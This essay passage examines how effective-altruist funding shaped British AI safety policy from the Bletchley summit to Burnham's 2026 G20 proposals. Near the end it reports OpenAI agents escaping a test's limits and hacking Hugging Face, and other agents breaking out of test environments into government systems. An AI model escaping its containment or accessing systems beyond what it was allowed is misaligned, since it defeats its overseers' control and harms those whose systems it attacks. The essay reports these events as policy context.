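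On this evidence, the government would very likely have paid much more attention to AI in 2023 even without effective altruists, and would probably have worried about weapons and cyberattacks. But it would have had more difficulty assembling a team within a few months that could also test for loss of control, because EA donors had supported much of the earlier work on that risk. Berger's claim about speed is therefore plausible. So is a narrower version of the critics' claim, that the movement influenced which risks the government looked for after it had decided to examine AI.

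### Does it matter where the concern came from?

Defenders can accept all this and ask what was wrong with it. Think tanks across the political spectrum send memos to ministers, donors fund this work, and departments borrow staff from outside. A charity that campaigned on biased algorithms would welcome the same access to government. Founders Pledge states openly in *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* that it supports the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for its "direct policy advice to senior officials".

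They also point out that the concern extends well beyond the movement, to scientists such as Hinton and Bengio, and that the movement's grantees do not all agree. Berger gives an example from biosecurity. Some researchers funded by Open Philanthropy found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, while RAND, another grantee, reported that the models available at the time did not increase the risk. Whittlestone is an even better example, because she was saying much the same as the critics. She told TIME that she was "almost worrying" that attention to extreme risks had gone too far, and that British policy was neglecting inequality, disinformation and concentrated power. She had encouraged officials to involve AI ethics experts in the summit.

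The origin of a concern also does not settle whether it is true. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a weapon, the result holds whoever paid for the test. This argument is weaker for loss of control, because in 2023 no experiment could show whether a future system would escape human control. Ministers had to rely on expert judgment, so it is reasonable to ask who those experts were and how they came to advise the government.

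The philosopher Huw Price argues that ministers should listen anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price had been academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was not a neutral observer, but his argument doesn't depend on longtermism. It starts from a rule of ordinary safety work that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In the simplest version, if a precaution costs C and the disaster would cost L, the precaution is worth taking when it reduces the disaster's probability by more than C divided by L, a threshold that falls as L grows.

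Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at around 1 in 100. The accident killed seven people, but an AI catastrophe might kill eight billion, so Price thinks the acceptable risk should be far lower. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper bound. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to dismiss the danger, who must show that it is extremely unlikely.

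Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI disaster. He replies that NASA's engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers often have to use rough expert estimates because doing nothing is also a choice. The second is that the rule would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price grants that this is a reasonable worry in general, but says that the probabilities experts give for AI are "very far from tiny".

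This is a good argument for having somebody in government study the risk. It is much less help in deciding how many people, or how much of a prime minister's time, the subject should get. Martin recalls that governments once prepared, in good faith, for a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came close to happening, and paid less attention to the software flaws behind everyday theft and disruption. Price agrees that time and money are finite, and he wants governments to deal with short-term and long-term risks together. But someone who agrees with that can still think Sunak got the balance wrong.

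The argument also relies heavily on experts. Price advises decision-makers to listen to them "insofar as you can tell who they are", and to disregard attacks on their motives unless these bear on the credibility of the advice. Critics would answer that the funding does bear on it. A minister in 2023 might have read a memo from GovAI, a test result from ARC Evals and the statement from the Center for AI Safety, and taken them for three independent warnings, although Open Philanthropy had funded all three organisations. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a different donor might have built up a different set of experts, though the shared funding does not make any of them wrong. GovAI wanted a wider range of funders, but gave organisational resilience as the reason.

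Critics have an even stronger case on disclosure. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) reproduces Politico's reporting on RAND's role in Washington. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend Open Philanthropy's gifts at his own discretion, and in September 2023 he joined the five-member trust that helps oversee Anthropic. The same month, the Taskforce, which was going to test Anthropic's models, announced that it would work with RAND. Nobody has shown that these ties affected a test, but the Taskforce had insisted that "a neutral third party" needed to develop the tests so that companies would not assess their own models.

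Its progress report said that appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but did not say who funded the outside organisations. Open Philanthropy published its grants, so a determined reader could have pieced the information together. The department should have saved readers that work by printing funders and financial interests beside the names, even if its advisers were entirely right about AI. The same would apply to advisers with money from Google or Microsoft.

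## What did the focus on catastrophic risk displace, and how much of it lasted?

To show that the focus on catastrophic risk displaced attention to present harms, critics need to identify work on bias, surveillance or jobs that the government would otherwise have done. Most published critics do not try to do this. The best evidence is what ministers did after 2023.

### The summit's guests and its declaration

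The best-known statement of this criticism was an open letter to Sunak on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The Trades Union Congress and two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, organised it, and more than 100 organisations and individuals signed. The signatories called the summit a "missed opportunity" because it concentrated on remote dangers and excluded people AI was already affecting, such as workers who had lost their jobs because of an algorithm's decision.

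The critics were right about the guest list. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American foreign policy think tank CSIS, reports that most of the civil society groups in town for the summit met at the British Library because they weren't invited to Bletchley. In *After the Summit*, Hawes and Hall (2023) judged the event a success but found this criticism hard to reject.

The complaint that the summit focused on catastrophic risk is only partly right. CSIS lists four kinds of risk that delegates discussed: misuse, unexpected new abilities, "rogue AI", and the spread of AI through society. The last included bias, lost jobs and the concentration of wealth in a few companies. Delegates were also calmer about extinction than the publicity suggested, and regarded current systems as "relatively easily controlled".

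In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing" fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and human rights. They welcomed work on these subjects in "existing fora and other relevant initiatives", but their new commitments, such as a network of researchers, covered only frontier AI.

British officials divided the work this way because the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI already dealt with other parts of AI governance, and China belonged to none of them. Hawes and Hall largely accepted this reasoning. They wrote that no other forum seemed about to take up long-term risk, and that it was "not obvious" the summit had held back international work on better-understood harms. But they published only a month after the summit, too early to know whether it had. They also thought it reasonable to suspect that the big technology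 companies had influenced the choice of subject.

In domestic policy, the government had planned little action on present harms that a focus on catastrophic risk could displace. The white paper had already put off any new law before Sunak met the heads of the AI companies, and when the Taskforce turned to testing models, it did so at the expense of the plan for "sovereign" British AI. Critics have yet to identify a bill, team or budget for present harms that ministers gave up in favour of the testing.

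At first, AISI also worked on some present harms. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Sunak's government gave it the job of studying how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias, for example in transport and emergency services. The institute also invited grant applications for research on these topics. So for its first fifteen months, the institute that critics associated with distant catastrophes probably added to the government's work on bias.

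### Public attention and government attention

Some critics make the broader claim that frightening stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI is doing now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

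This is good evidence against the idea that the public can only worry about one kind of risk, but weaker evidence about governments. A newspaper reader can take on a new worry without dropping another, but a department that assigns an official to biological weapons cannot also have that official working full-time on hiring software, and Parliament has time for a limited number of bills. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation, quotes someone who worked in Downing Street after ChatGPT's release describing a "tense" competition over AI for funding, staff and power. But the rivals in Dunn's account were technology teams, none of which worked mainly on present harms.

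Two parliamentary reports from late 2026 allow a more direct test. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, described sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. Many existing laws may apply to such cases, but the committee found the law overall "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating the regulators. It wanted a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

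The committee thought ministers had concentrated on growth, while taking "important steps to reduce some risks, especially around national security". This supports a modest version of the critics' charge, because ministers gave national security attention that they didn't give to discrimination.

In November, however, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the most powerful models had no dedicated law either, and identified ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements. The government has no statutory power to demand access to a model and no power to halt its release, and no rule requires companies to report dangerous incidents. AISI depends on the companies' cooperation.

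Britain has fewer rules on catastrophic risk than on discrimination or data protection. If worry about catastrophe had crowded out rules on present harms, one would expect more rules on catastrophe by now. The reluctance to burden business that Michelle Donelan expressed in the white paper better explains the gaps in both areas. The MPs on the business committee also did not treat the two subjects as competing, since they proposed controls on frontier AI and a framework of digital rights in the same report.

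### Labour's promised law and its plan for growth

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, which Sunak had declined to do. Ritchie and colleagues noted in 2025 that Labour had not yet done so. In February of that year Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, was still telling The Times that he would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements compulsory.

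He never got the law passed, and by autumn 2026 ministers had become vaguer about their plans. On 23 September Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the chair of the business committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and even which risks they should cover. By 2 December, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), ministers had decided to seek an international agreement before introducing dedicated legislation.

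The EA-funded researchers at GovAI followed their 2023 paper on licensing with a 2025 proposal for a regulator. Three prime ministers have held office since the first paper, and none has passed a law establishing either one, which fits poorly with the strongest version of the critique.

Labour instead pursued growth. Dunn traces this to a cabinet meeting in November 2024. Ministers were short of money, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told them how AI could make the state faster and more productive. Simon Case, then head of the civil service, remembered them thinking, "This is the way out of this problem." In January 2025 the government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, in which Matt Clifford made 50 recommendations on computing power, data and the use of AI in public services. The spending review that June put £2 billion into it.

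Hassabis had also briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, and Clifford had helped prepare the Bletchley summit. Both had access to two prime ministers of different parties, and quite different policies followed, so access alone did not determine what the government did. What each prime minister wanted from his advisers seems to have mattered at least as much. Sunak wanted an international role, and Keir Starmer wanted savings.

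### The renaming of AISI

In February 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. British ministers cited concerns about global governance and national security. The refusal is little evidence of the British government's view of catastrophic risk, because the declaration was mainly about other things.

Days later Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as concerns, and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* cited Politico's finding that the institute had also edited its website, changing "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" and removing references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare.

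This is a clear case of the government dropping work on a present harm. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, told Meyer it was unclear whether ministers still had a plan to deal with the harms AISI would stop working on. Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias and got no reply before publication.

Commentators disagreed about whether the focus on catastrophic risk had also ended. Meyer thought AISI no longer appeared to focus on AI "running amok". Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at Nottingham, argued in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that Britain had shifted away from AI safety altogether and that its institute now studied only security. Transformer, by contrast, wrote that the institute was refocusing on catastrophic and existential risks, and quoted Ian Hogarth, still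 its chair, saying that AISI took "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems seriously".

Transformer was right about this, judging by what AISI did next. Within six months it announced the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Rachovitsa was too pessimistic about AISI's social research, some of which continued, although the work on bias did not. AISI later published a study of political persuasion, based on chatbot conversations with nearly 80,000 British people, which found that training a model to persuade made it less accurate. Another AISI study, from December 2025, found that nearly a tenth of UK citizens were using AI systems for emotional purposes every week.

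None of this shows that effective altruists got bias removed. Meyer and Transformer both attributed the change to Donald Trump's return to office. His administration was hostile to anything resembling diversity policy, and Transformer described the new name as mostly an attempt to please him. Kyle said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy".

Still, some people who worried mainly about catastrophe welcomed the decision to drop bias. Transformer called it sensible and argued that joining ethics to safety had made it harder to win political support for either. This is close to what critics had feared in 2023, because some of those who cared more about safety were justifying a government's decision to drop ethics.

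### Sunak and Clifford at Anthropic

Later in 2025 Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. Former ministers had to seek official advice before taking such jobs. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that he had not met one-to-one with the company while in office, and that the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about it. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he had set up with his wife.

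The committee did see risks, because Sunak's policies "could be seen as beneficial to a company such as Anthropic" and his appointment might appear to offer unfair access to government. It therefore told him to stay out of British lobbying and contracts, and to limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics. Those restrictions expired in July 2026, two years after he left office, but the ban on using privileged information has no end date.

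Clifford's move was more controversial. In a letter to Narayan on 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, objected that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She called this "a clear conflict of interest", since much of the research ARIA funds involves AI, and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two organisations.

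One AI company has employed both the prime minister who launched the summit and the adviser who helped him prepare it. These appointments support the industry version of the critique better than anything The Citizens published about Clifford's investments. They don't show what either man believes about AI risk, and a job in 2025 or 2026 cannot prove a motive in 2023. But a member of the public could fairly ask whether British ministers and their advisers are independent enough of the companies they are supposed to test.

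### Andy Burnham and the return of loss of control

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the technology department. AISI moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and Narayan, its minister, began attending Cabinet. The institute had to move when its department closed, but Burnham could have put it under the business department, which took on much of the technology brief.

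By then the institute had become useful for reasons that had little to do with extinction. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which let it look for vulnerabilities before the models reached critical infrastructure. They added that a British industry had grown around it, employing more than 12,500 people to check AI systems. Cavanaugh was a summer fellow at GovAI, so he was not a neutral judge, but even a prime minister with no interest in longtermism would have had good reason to keep such an institute.

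The AI Security Institute's warnings then became more urgent. On 29 November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), told Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Existing safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), and the institute knew of no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

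Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. In the transcript, published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he credited Sunak with establishing the institute and called it "a global asset". He said he did not want to create a sense "that all is doom", much as Sunak had tried to reassure people in 2023. Burnham had just spoken to Hassabis and Dario Amodei, and planned to speak to Sam Altman. Sunak had met the same three men in May 2023. Burnham told the MPs that people in the AI companies were themselves worried and wanted governments to intervene.

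Henry de Zoete, one of the letter's two signatories, links the two periods. According to Dunn, he arrived in Downing Street in 2022 and heard that OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models. He arranged for the British government to get the same briefing. De Zoete had worked with Dominic Cummings on the Vote Leave campaign, and The Citizens did not include him in its profiles. Dunn's account suggests that the warnings reached Sunak's staff directly from the companies as well as through think tanks.

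A critic might reply that the concern survived because the 2023 appointments built it into an institution, which now briefs each new prime minister on the risks its founders chose. This reply has some support, since Burnham named AISI as one of his main sources, and some of the Taskforce's first recruits and partners came from organisations with EA funding.

But ministers in 2026 could also point to actual events, which Sunak largely could not. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the hack. The business committee also cited AI agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre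 in November than in the previous six months combined, and he suspected that AI had helped someone attack the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Although these events don't prove that AI could cause extinction, a minister no longer has to trust a particular group of experts to think that control might fail. An attack on the benefits system is also a present harm by anyone's definition.

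Burnham's response, like Sunak's, relied on diplomacy. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four proposed guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". The list omits bias and discrimination, although the human rights committee had asked for a law on those harms eleven weeks earlier. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, welcomed the principles but asked whether the companies would cooperate, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about the company's safety work.

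Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, but warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. If the government waits for their agreement before it legislates, the law Labour promised in 2024 will depend largely on those two countries.
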